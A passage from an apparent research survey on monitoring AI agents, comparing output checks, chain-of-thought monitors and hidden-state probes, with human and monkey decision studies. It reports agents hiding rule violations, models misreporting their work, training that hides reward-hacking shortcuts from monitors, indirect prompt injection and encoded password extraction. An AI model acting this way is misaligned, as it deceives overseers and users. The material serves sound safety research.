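An email to Dana alone would pass the recipient rule even if the agent had made up the sales figures. More generally, a call can look innocent even when its purpose is not. Critics of the inspection view argue that the operator then needs to know why the model is making the call.

An AI system's written reasoning sometimes reveals misconduct that its output hides. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected reply from a tool and broke an explicit rule. Its message to the user hid the violation, but its reasoning mentioned both the rule and the concealment. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study of cheating on coding tasks, found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs. Anthropic also regards checks on actions and reasoning as complementary, although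 its own checker does not use the reasoning.

A model's reasoning can be as uninformative as its output. *why do models task game*, which mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models misreported the work they had done, often without any sign of a plan to deceive. A typical chain of thought just before a false report was "Let me summarize what I've done."

Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts, meaning that it satisfied the automatic grader without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

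- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts also increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without what Google calls "thought visibility", mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

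This is strong evidence against relying on the written reasoning, but weaker evidence against inspecting the output. To count the shortcuts that the model had stopped mentioning, Google had to recognise them by some means other than the reasoning, and the report refers to characteristics of the solutions. The results also don't show that a probe would have detected these shortcuts.

Models may become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write in it. The paper predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way, though it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect. *How AI systems are becoming harder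 to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar decline in monitorability in tests of models before release.

Training can repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a small model they had trained to cheat on coding tasks and hide this from a monitor. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict than other chains of thought for the same task did. The monitor had caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before this training and caught 37.4% after it, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated less often, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

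### Probes compared with monitors that read the reasoning

A model's hidden states might contain what drives its answer even when its reasoning leaves that out. Chan and colleagues tested this with harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. They studied open models whose training in mathematical and scientific reasoning had made them less likely to refuse such requests. A monitor received the request and the model's reasoning, and had to predict whether the model would refuse or give harmful instructions.

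The probe used the hidden state at the end of a sentence of reasoning. The text monitors included a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, GPT-4.1-nano, and classifiers that look for harmful content. The table gives F1 scores for one model, s1.1-7B, on three sets of harmful requests. F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the monitor found.

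| Test set | Probe | Best text monitor | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller test of 60 examples. In one case that misled text monitors, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and decided not to answer, but then gave the instructions anyway.

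The probe's advantage depends on the model and the measure. On two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the probe had the highest F1. But when Chan and colleagues used precision-recall AUC, which covers every threshold, a text classifier scored 53.2 to the probe's 52.7 on one model and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1-nano was given no training examples, while the probe had many. F1 here measures how well a monitor finds refusals, not the share of harmful answers it would catch.

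On StrongReject, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judge that reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. The probe's starting score was already close to the best text monitor's score after reading all of the reasoning. Some of that early success may come from the request itself, since models refuse some requests more readily than others.

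Later work mostly supports the use of probes. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes that need little compute classified harmful content better than several much larger language models did. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), tracking a probe's score throughout the reasoning made it easier to identify cases where safe-looking reasoning led to an unsafe answer. On three benchmarks, the extra training that Anwar and colleagues tested improved predictions of unsafe behaviour from both the text and the hidden states, so better reasoning does not necessarily make probes redundant.

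A supporter of the inspection view can accept these findings. Chan and colleagues compared ways to predict an answer before it appears, and they took the correct labels from an automatic judge that read the finished answer. An operator who held the answer could use the same judge and would match those labels every time. The experiment shows that hidden states can predict the answer better than written reasoning does, but it does not show that using them is better than waiting for the answer and inspecting it.

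### Output that cannot wait

Holding output for inspection is harder when people receive it as the model produces it. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs ten seconds for a 500-token answer, and the user would see nothing in that time if software held the whole answer. Holding only the latest 50 tokens would cut the delay to one second, but that is still an awkward pause in a spoken conversation. The software would also have to release the start of an answer before the model had written the end.

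There is even less time to inspect a robot's actions. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres in the half second that the email was held. Software can check each motor command against speed and position limits before sending it, but a check that takes half a second would come too late to prevent a collision.

Developers also cannot hold calls to tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, for inspection, but Anthropic could.

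Early reading can also save computation. If a probe can predict a harmful answer halfway through the reasoning, stopping there saves the other half. But an operator who stops one run in a hundred would save only about 0.5% of the total, if all runs are equally long. Xu and colleagues saved more by cutting reasoning short on easy questions, but this does little for safety.

### What remains for early reading

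A hidden purpose is a reason to inspect the model's internal state, but not necessarily before the model writes the call. The software can hold the email to Dana, run a probe on the hidden states from the finished call and the reasoning before it, and release the email only if it passes both the probe and the recipient rule. The probe then has more hidden states to read than it would have had at the end of the prompt.

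Early reading still has a clear advantage when output takes effect as it appears, as with live speech, streamed text and robot motion. It can also help when the system has to act before the model starts to answer, such as by looking up a fact or passing the request to a person, and when a run is expensive enough that the savings from stopping it partway justify occasionally stopping one by mistake. The case for early reading is much weaker for an email, a refund or a deletion, which can all wait half a second.

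## Does the signal show the coming action or only the situation?

A probe that predicts a deletion may have detected the agent's choice, or only that the request is about deleting files. In either case, it would predict well if most such requests end in a deletion. People who think choices are settled early tend to treat a good prediction as a sign of a choice. Their critics ask whether the probe can distinguish between similar situations that lead to different actions.

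### Predicting a player from past moves

Rock-paper-scissors players have habits. The Markov chain that Moerel and colleagues fitted to past moves predicted most players' moves better than guessing, without any EEG data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used similar models to beat people at the game. A decoder that picked up a trace of earlier rounds in a player's brain could therefore predict the next move without detecting a decision about it.

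Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, tested how well habits alone predict choices. They repeated, without a scanner, the 2008 experiment in which brain scans had predicted a left or right button press with about 60% accuracy. Their classifier used only the person's previous press and predicted the next one with 61.6% accuracy. A later version of the original experiment, with finer scans, had reached 57%.

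The 61.6% accuracy is for the 12 of 20 students who used both buttons about equally often. Lages and Jaworska took this selection rule from the 2008 experiment, which excluded 24 of its 36 participants. With 19 students included, accuracy fell to 55.4%, not significantly better than guessing. These averages are rough because each student made only 32 choices and individual accuracies ranged from 27% to 82%. In a second experiment, 11 people chose between adding and subtracting two numbers, and the previous choice predicted the next one 64.1% of the time. On the same task, predictions from brain scans had been correct 71% of the time using one region and 61% using another.

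The 2008 researchers analysed equal numbers of left and right presses to guard against habits, but this does not rule out habits in the order of presses. Suppose a person switches buttons 60% of the time. Left and right will still be equally common, but guessing the opposite of the last press will be right 60% of the time. Lages and Jaworska therefore ask researchers to balance pairs of successive presses, with equal numbers of left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The last press then cannot be used to predict the next, so a decoder that still works must be using something else.

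Lages and Jaworska say their results are not sufficient to dismiss the brain findings, and the original team had a good reply. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accept that the previous choice predicted the next one about 62% to 64% of the time. But a leftover trace of the previous choice would have to be very clear to explain their results. If the link between successive choices is 63%, a decoder that reads the previous choice with accuracy a will predict the next one with accuracy

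0.63a + 0.37(1 − a)

Reaching 60% would require a to be about 0.88. When the team trained their classifier to identify the previous choice from the same brain activity, it failed.

That is strong evidence that the signal is not just a leftover. It doesn't show whether adding the brain signal would make a prediction from habits more accurate, because neither paper reports a decoder that used both.

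Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, analyzed both kinds of information together, using body movement instead of brain activity. They tracked the wrists of 38 pairs of players over 300 games of rock-paper-scissors. A classifier identified the coming throw from wrist movement 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and did about as well on the first of the three swings as on the last.

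The researchers then used the opponent's movement and several models of the players' recent history to try to explain who won each game. History explained much more than movement, but the two together explained more than either alone. In decisive games where they pointed to different moves, players won 60.6% of the time when their move matched the best history model and 42.7% when it matched the movement. A real signal from the body can therefore be less useful than the record of past games.

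### Planted instructions that an agent may or may not obey

Suppose a user asks an AI agent when the next yoga class is. The agent opens the calendar, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send an email first. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The agent may send the email, or ignore the instruction and answer the question.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes the presence of the planted instruction (exposure) from the agent's own unsafe tool call (commitment). "Commitment" means only that the agent goes on to obey the instruction, not that its choice was already final, so "compliance" is a clearer word here.

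The main experiment used 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set for these attacks. Sinha gave each task to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once without an attack and once with each of six planted instructions, which makes 280 cases:

| | No unsafe call | Unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| No planted instruction | 40 | 0 |
| Planted instruction | 99 | 141 |

Every unsafe case was exposed to planted instructions, so a probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the other 139 can do fairly well just by recognising those instructions. A detector that recognised them perfectly, and used no other information, would rank each unsafe case above the 40 clean ones and level with the 99 resisted attacks. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be (40 + 99/2)/139, or about 0.64.

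Sinha first trained a probe that compared each hidden state with the average state for unsafe cases and the average for all others. The probe separated resisted attacks from clean cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC was only 0.672 when distinguishing obeyed attacks from resisted ones before the agent acted.

The probe's alarms gave little indication of what the agent would do next, though an operator who looked only at the alarms could easily have missed this. The probe flagged all 141 unsafe calls before they happened, but it also flagged all 99 attacks that the agent resisted and 18 of the 40 clean cases. Such an alarm could still be a reason to check the agent's next call more carefully.

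### Training only on exposed cases

Sinha then trained new probes on the 240 exposed cases alone, so that recognising an attack no longer helped. A logistic probe predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.853, using only hidden states from one and two steps before the unsafe call. Two steps was the longest possible warning because each case had three steps and the unsafe call came at the third.

About half of the rise from 0.672 to 0.853 came from choosing better training cases, and the other half came from switching to a better type of probe. The original type reached 0.763 when retrained on exposed cases.

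A text baseline with no access to the model did just as well as the hidden states, scoring 0.855. It counted words and word pairs in the text the agent had read, giving less weight to those that appear in many documents. A cruder word counter scored only 0.793. If Sinha had tested only the cruder counter, the hidden states would have appeared to contain information that the text did not.

Both scores depended partly on recognising the task. Each office task appeared with six planted instructions, so ordinary cross-validation put versions of the same task in both the training and test data. When Sinha kept all versions of a task together, the probe fell to 0.795 and the text baseline to 0.780. The attacker's goal mattered less. When Sinha left out each of the six goals in turn, the probe's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.95, while a predictor using only the goal could have reached at most 0.63.

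Acting on either predictor would mean many false alarms. To catch 90% of the unsafe calls, the probe would also have flagged 34% of the resisted attacks, and the text baseline would have flagged 39%.

Sinha also gave Qwen the same text and asked how likely it was to comply. Its answers identified exposure almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985) but predicted its compliance with an AUROC of only 0.615. Another approach used a second model to translate hidden states into English. A classifier reached 0.570 when trained on one translation of each state and 0.704 when trained on three. For the yoga cases, the translations mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appeared nowhere in the task.

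Results for two more models are similar for compliance but quite different for the first kind of training. In the table, "mixed" means training on unsafe cases versus all others, and brackets show the scores with related tasks kept together.

| Model | Unsafe calls / exposed cases | Mixed: exposure | Mixed: compliance | Exposed only: probe | Exposed only: text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
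| Qwen2.5-7B | 141 / 240 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 / 480 | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 201 / 480 | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

The 0.282 for Mistral means its probe usually rated clean cases as more dangerous than resisted attacks. Sinha notes that 313 of the 353 safe cases in Mistral's training data were resisted attacks, which would push a probe towards distinguishing obeyed attacks from resisted ones. But the mix for OLMo was similar (279 of 319), and its probe learned to detect both exposure and compliance. The mix of cases is therefore a poor guide to what a probe has learned, and researchers have to test for exposure and compliance separately.

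This might explain some of the disagreement about early warnings. Sinha cites a 2026 study by Fomin, David and LeVi, in which a direction perfectly separated the researchers' constructed examples but did not fire in any of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely. A probe trained on the wrong comparison could produce this result even if the hidden states contained information about the action. Sinha did not reanalyse their data, so this is only one possible explanation.

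### Where hidden states still add something

Hidden states had their clearest advantage in detecting exposure, where the probe scored 1.000 and the better of the two word counters scored 0.908. But Qwen's own judgment of the text scored 0.985, so a more capable reader of the text closes most of that gap.

For compliance, Mistral provides the best evidence. With related tasks kept together, its probe scored 0.05 higher than the text baseline. The probe and baseline scored nearly the same for Qwen and the same for OLMo.

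Sinha also tested the Qwen predictors on new material. On four other styles of attack, the simpler probe, which compares averages, scored 0.756 and the text baseline scored 0.794. On a set of travel tasks, the probe scored 0.837 and the baseline 0.717, but this set contained only 15 unsafe calls. When Sinha pooled all the new material, the two scored almost the same, at 0.724 and 0.723. The logistic probe, which had done best on the original tasks, fell to 0.572 and 0.684 on the two sets. Sinha chose the simpler probe as the main monitor only after seeing these results.

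Even a probe that is no more accurate than a word counter would be useful when an auditor has no text to read, perhaps because the company removes private messages from its logs. Two predictors with equal scores may also be right about different cases, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. Sinha compares the probe and the word counter but does not report a predictor that combines them.

In *Why2Speak*, when the model gave its decision immediately, a probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted that decision much better than a text baseline did, but only one token ahead. When the model reasoned first, the early scores of the probe and the text baseline were too close to tell apart.

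### Passwords and cheating

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studied attacks that try to make an agent reveal passwords or access keys. The attacker may ask for the password in encoded form so that an output filter doesn't recognise it. The paper's probe separated these attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.998 before Qwen-7B wrote any output.

This compares the two rows of the table for planted instructions. The researchers do not report separate results for attacks the model resisted, so we can't tell from the 0.998 whether the probe would distinguish an agent about to reveal a password from one about to refuse.

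The four text detectors in the same comparison scored between 0.73 and 0.90, but they read the model's output, where encoding hides the password. A text baseline for this probe would have to read the prompt. Chauhan and Revankar separately tested an input filter, which caught 60% of attacks with a 15% false-alarm rate, while the probe caught 88% with a 1.5% false-alarm rate. This is some evidence that reading the hidden states works better than reading the prompt. However, they don't describe training the filter on the probe's examples, and a trained filter might have done much better. They call their figures controlled-lab results and warn that scores this high need careful checks.

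In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used to grade it without doing the task properly. They trained one version of a Qwen model on benign examples (Control), one on examples of reward hacking (Hack), and three on mixtures of the two. All five then played a text game about household tasks, which the researchers had modified to include ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. At each step, a detector scored the model's hidden states for signs of reward hacking.

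| Version | Average detector score | Steps with a cheating action |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hack | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated, while Mix50 cheated in almost half of its steps. The researchers built the detector to tell Hack from Control, so its labels came from how each model had been trained, not from what the model did next. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a tendency that leads to cheating only in some circumstances.

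Their results on predicting the next step support this only in part. For bad actions in general, including invalid ones, the detector alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, raised this to 0.667. For cheating actions, the detector alone scored 0.769 and the full combination scored 0.756, so the added information did not clearly help.

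### The early tool-call probes

Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text baseline for the probes that predicted tool calls before any reasoning, so their AUROC of more than 0.90 doesn't show how much the probes found beyond what could be predicted from the request and the tool list. In When2Call, some examples come with an empty list of tools, and a very simple program could predict that those won't end in a call. In BFCL, a program that compared the words of the request with the tool descriptions might also do well. When Wu and colleagues compared text with hidden states for predicting the choice between tools, text alone did about as well.

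The steering experiments show that the direction affects the choice, but they don't show whether it represents the coming action or only the situation. If it represented "a suitable tool is available", adding it would also produce tool calls. The "Baby Shark" example fits this reading, since the steered model treated the volume tool as a way to play the song.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* shows that a probe can detect the situation even when the model's action does not match it. The researchers made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. Probes predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, including cases where the model did not act on the information. A high score means the probe can recognise a task the model will fail without tools, whether or not the model then calls one.

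### Controls that would settle the matter

A convincing test needs cases where the situation is the same and the action differs. Training and testing only on exposed cases is a good start, but the documents still differ, and the text baseline uses those differences.

Researchers could remove the differences by running one prompt many times with random token choices. This works for probes that read the hidden state during the reasoning, provided that the text baseline gets the same reasoning to read. It cannot work at the end of the prompt, because the hidden state there depends only on the prompt. The probe therefore gives every run the same score, whether or not the run ends in a deletion. Researchers can still check whether the score at that point matches how often each prompt leads to the action. They could run each of several hundred similar prompts 100 times and see whether the probe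 correctly ranks the prompts by how often the action occurs. Sinha used a setting without random choices, so each case had only one outcome.

Everything in that early hidden state comes from the prompt, so no probe could beat a perfect text predictor, such as one that ran a second copy of the model. Beating a practical text baseline shows only that the model has already computed something the baseline could not get from the words. The baseline should therefore be strong and trained on the same examples as the probe. Researchers should also train a predictor on the text and hidden states together. If it beats the text baseline, the hidden states add something, even if the probe and the baseline score equally well on their own.

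The last requirement is new tasks with enough examples of both outcomes, which are hard to find. The travel set had only 15 unsafe calls. The 95% interval for AUROC was 0.745 to 0.918 for the probe and 0.579 to 0.841 for the text baseline. These intervals overlap, so the probe's apparent advantage could be chance. Sinha also tried banking tasks and tasks set in the messaging service Slack, but Qwen resisted all 249 attacks there, so there were no unsafe calls to predict.

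## When is the choice fixed, and can it still change?

Even if a probe correctly detects that an agent is on course to delete files, and not just that the request concerns old files, the model could still change its choice before it writes the tool call. Such changes should be rare if choices settle early, but common if early signals are only leanings and the model still has something to work out. Researchers have looked for these changes in people, monkeys and language models. How often they find them depends on the kind of choice and on what they count as fixed.

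### Stopping a movement the brain has begun to prepare

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has started. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same group, describes the experiment as a duel. Ten people each faced a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red.

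At first the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier to recognise when a press was coming. In the later stages, the computer turned the light red whenever the classifier detected a coming press, and electrodes on the calf recorded when the leg began to move. People won a point in about two thirds of trials when the light was random, but in only about one third when the classifier controlled it.

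When the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, people almost never moved, even though the readiness potential can begin more than a second before a movement. When it came later, they could not keep from starting to move, but in some trials they still stopped before pressing the button.

A trial in which the light turned red and nobody moved is ambiguous, because the classifier may simply have raised a false alarm. Two checks suggest that at least some of these trials were real cancellations:

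- In 40% of the later trials, the computer recorded its detection without changing the light. Many of these silent detections came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement that then went ahead, so the classifier could detect preparation that early.
- A separate sign of preparation, a change in certain brain rhythms, was present when the classifier had triggered the light and nobody moved. It was absent when the light had turned red at random.

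Part of the 200 milliseconds is presumably the time a person needs to see the light and react, so the last point at which the brain can stop the action may come later. *Probing for intentions* cites an estimate of about 130 milliseconds from another method. The Berlin group expects this limit to vary from trial to trial and thinks it may be impossible to identify in a single trial. It therefore advises against letting such a device trigger any critical action, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

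A detector can therefore correctly identify the movement a person is preparing but still be wrong about what the person does, because the person can cancel the movement. In a record of predictions and outcomes, a cancelled movement looks the same as a false alarm.

### Changes of mind in monkeys

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) tracked individual decisions closely enough to see them reverse. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and reached for the target on that side. Electrodes with 192 channels recorded activity in the brain areas that plan and produce movements.

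Every 10 milliseconds, a computer converted the latest brain activity into one number. Its sign gave the predicted side, and its size gave the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, log-odds of 1 a 73% chance, and log-odds of 3 a 95% chance. By the end of the longest displays, the predictions were right 99% of the time for one monkey and 98% for the other.

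To test whether the log-odds decoded from brain activity predicted the choice partway through a trial, the researchers removed the dots as soon as the log-odds reached a chosen level, and the monkey had to answer immediately. The share of correct predictions differed from the share the log-odds implied by less than two percentage points on average. Brain activity from earlier in the trial predicted the choice less well, so a reading quickly goes out of date.

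The experiment also had something like a text baseline, a prediction from the motion on the screen alone, which was correct in 74.5% of trials for one monkey and 71.5% for the other. Adding the average brain signal for that kind of trial raised the accuracy by two or three percentage points, and adding the reading from the individual trial raised it by more than ten.

The computer then looked for trials in which the number clearly favoured one side and then switched to the other. It found 985 such changes of mind in one monkey and 1,727 in the other. They were more common when the motion was weak and early in the trial, and they were more likely to correct a mistake than to introduce one. Earlier studies of changes of mind had found the same three patterns. Peixoto and colleagues had trained the decoder only on final choices, so switches that were just noise would not be expected to show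 these patterns.

New evidence also had less effect as a trial went on. When the number was already far from zero, a brief pulse of extra motion moved it less, as one would expect if the monkey had largely stopped weighing the evidence by then.

In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, two monkeys could freely choose either of two targets, instead of having to judge a picture. Most of their free choices were quick and unwavering, but in some the brain activity first indicated one target and then the other, and in others it showed no clear plan for a while.

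### A definition of commitment for a language model

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same unit for a language model. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in a five-line template: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

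At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how probable the model would find each verdict if it came next:

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.08 at that point and "no" a probability of 0.01, "yes" is eight times as probable, and δ is ln 8, or about 2.1. Both probabilities can be small because the model is usually about to write something else. We can calculate δ directly from the model's output probabilities, without a probe.

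The commitment point is the earliest token before the verdict that meets three conditions:

1. δ favours the answer that the model eventually gives.
2. δ is at least 2 in size, which corresponds to about 88% confidence.
3. The favoured answer does not change again before the verdict appears.

The lead time is the number of tokens from that point to the first token where a simple program can read the verdict from the text. The values of δ in the example below are invented, but the timing matches the average for this task.

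| Token | δ | Chance of "yes" | Commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6 | 93% | No, because the favourite changes later |
| 15 | −0.9 | 29% | No, because it favours "no" |
| 24 | +0.8 | 69% | No, because δ is below 2 |
| 26 | +2.2 | 90% | Yes |
| 35 | +1.5 | 82% | Already committed, since "yes" is still the favourite |
| 43 | – | – | The verdict "yes" appears |

The lead time is 43 − 26 = 17 tokens. The reading at token 8 was correct and more confident than the one at token 26, but it doesn't count because the favoured answer switched to "no" between the two readings.

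Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, with 64 to 96 examples each, and repeated all four with stricter control of the output format. The last column is about a rule for detecting commitment while the model is still writing.

| Task | Verdict appears (token) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter rerun | Simple live rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
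| Same, with a reworded template | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Same, with "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The lead did not depend much on the threshold. When δ was raised from 2 to 8, which requires almost complete certainty, the mean lead on the original task was still 13.7 tokens. The measure also tracks the answer the model will give rather than the correct one. In eight of the cases where the model got the comparison task wrong, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens early.

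A lead of 17 tokens is less impressive than it sounds. The template makes the model write the total and then "even" or "odd" before the verdict, so a person reading along could also work out the answer before the program registers it. The median lead on the original task was only 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the verdict. In the stricter rerun, the mean lead was 3.5 tokens, close to the distance from "even" or "odd" to the verdict. On the even-or-odd tasks, the model may often have committed to its choice at about the point where its own text revealed the answer.

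The comparison task is better evidence that the model commits early. On average, its choice was fixed about five tokens into a 37-token text, before it could have written both sums. One can often tell which of two sums is larger without adding them up exactly, but whether a sum is even depends on every number in it.

### What rerunning the model can and cannot show

If the software always picks the most probable token, stopping the model partway and letting it continue cannot show when the choice was fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the answer is guaranteed to be the same however early the restart, because the model will pick the same tokens as before.

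In such a run, the answer is in one sense fixed as soon as the prompt is complete, just as the result of a long multiplication is fixed before anyone works it out. But the model may not have computed the answer yet, and its hidden state may not represent it.

With random sampling, runs from the same point can end differently, so restarting the model many times is informative. *Forking Fast* (2026) studies efficient ways to do this. The method samples many continuations from points along a text and records how often each final answer occurs. These frequencies usually stay flat or drift slowly over long stretches, then change suddenly at what the paper calls forking points. A single token can cause such a change.

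Suppose the agent asked to delete old backups has just written "These files look like duplicates". The next token has a 90% chance of being a full stop and a 10% chance of being "but". The model deletes the files in 95% of continuations after the full stop, but in only 20% after "but". Before that token is sampled, the chance of deletion is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5%. Afterwards, it is either 95% or 20%.

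Under random sampling, the choice is therefore not yet fixed at the 88% threshold. If the software required an answer when δ was exactly 2, the model would give the less favoured one about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues used no random draws in their main experiments, and they leave open whether commitment under sampling should refer to a single run or to the distribution of possible answers.

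The difference between a choice that did not change and one that could not change matters to anyone who wants to know whether an action can still be prevented. In a single run, the favoured option may stay the same after a certain token, even though other runs from that token might have ended differently. A low rate of change across finished runs shows that reversals are uncommon, but measuring how likely a reversal still was at a given point requires sampling repeatedly from that point.

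### Commitment in hindsight

The third condition in the definition, that the favourite does not change again, depends on what happens later, so researchers can check it in a finished text but not while monitoring the model as it writes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the simple rule in the table above, which declares commitment as soon as δ reaches 2 in size and the last three available readings favour the same answer. On the three even-or-odd tasks, it was right 51% or 52% of the time, no better than chance. It usually declared commitment within the first token or so, before the model had added anything up, and on the original task the favoured answer then changed more than four times on average. On the comparison task, where early favourites usually lasted, the rule was right 95% of the time.

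Better rules exist for tasks like these. In the stricter rerun, the researchers chose a rule for each task using some of the texts and tested it on the others. These rules were right 90% to 100% of the time, with an average lead of 6 to 18 tokens. But they also required the model to be a certain percentage of the way through the text, such as 65%. That percentage is easy to estimate in a fixed five-line template, but not in an open-ended chain of thought.

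Another approach is to count a change of answer only once it has lasted. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately, a method called forced answering. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer briefly switched and switched back about three times per chain of thought. Their "hold-for-k" rule ignores a new answer until it has appeared k times in a row. With k = 3, the sequence C, C, C, B, C, D, D, D becomes seven Cs followed by one D. The rule removes the brief switch to B and records the change to D two sentences after it first appeared.

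This rule uses only past answers, so it can run live. But it shows only that an answer has lasted for k sentences, and the answer could still change in the next one.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of following an answer through the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B:

- Attention probes predicted the final answer from the hidden states of all the tokens so far, using learned weights to emphasise the informative ones.
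- Forced answering showed what the model would say if it had to stop there.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and judged whether the model had indicated an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text monitor could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On one history question, the model wrote that it needed to recall a term and worked through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence barely changed.

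On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started low and improved together. The contrast between easy and hard questions was stronger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose probes and forced answers still did somewhat better than the text monitor on the hard ones. Model size also mattered. On MMLU questions, the smallest of the smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 showed its answer clearly only in the second half of its reasoning.

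The gap between the probe and the text monitor does not measure how much the text conceals, because the researchers let the monitor reply "N/A" so that it would not work out the answer itself. A reader who knew the history term could have predicted the model's answer from the question alone. Forced answering better supports the claim that the choice is settled early, because it shows that the model would already have given its final answer.

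Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing at this task. On MMLU, their accuracy was at most 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing and 87.98% for the best attention probe, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the research company where most of the team work. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* also reports near-random results for safety-related behaviour from probes that used only the last token.

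This result may differ from the high scores that linear probes achieved on tool calls and yes-or-no answers because those studies trained each probe for one fixed position, such as the end of the prompt. Boppana and colleagues wanted a single probe to work at any token in a long chain of thought, where most tokens concern something other than the final answer. A monitor that checks the wrong token could therefore classify a model as undecided when it isn't.

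A probe's prediction can change even after it reaches high confidence. In one example, the model had to choose what a line of code would print in Python 3, but the code followed the rules of Python 2. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reached 90% after the model's reasoning had covered each option. At step 38, the reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe switched to another answer. A prediction made when the probe reached 90% would have been wrong.

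Even a good probe should make such errors. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. About one in ten of those predictions should therefore fail, and in some of those cases the model will have actually changed its choice.

### A sharp boundary in the reasoning

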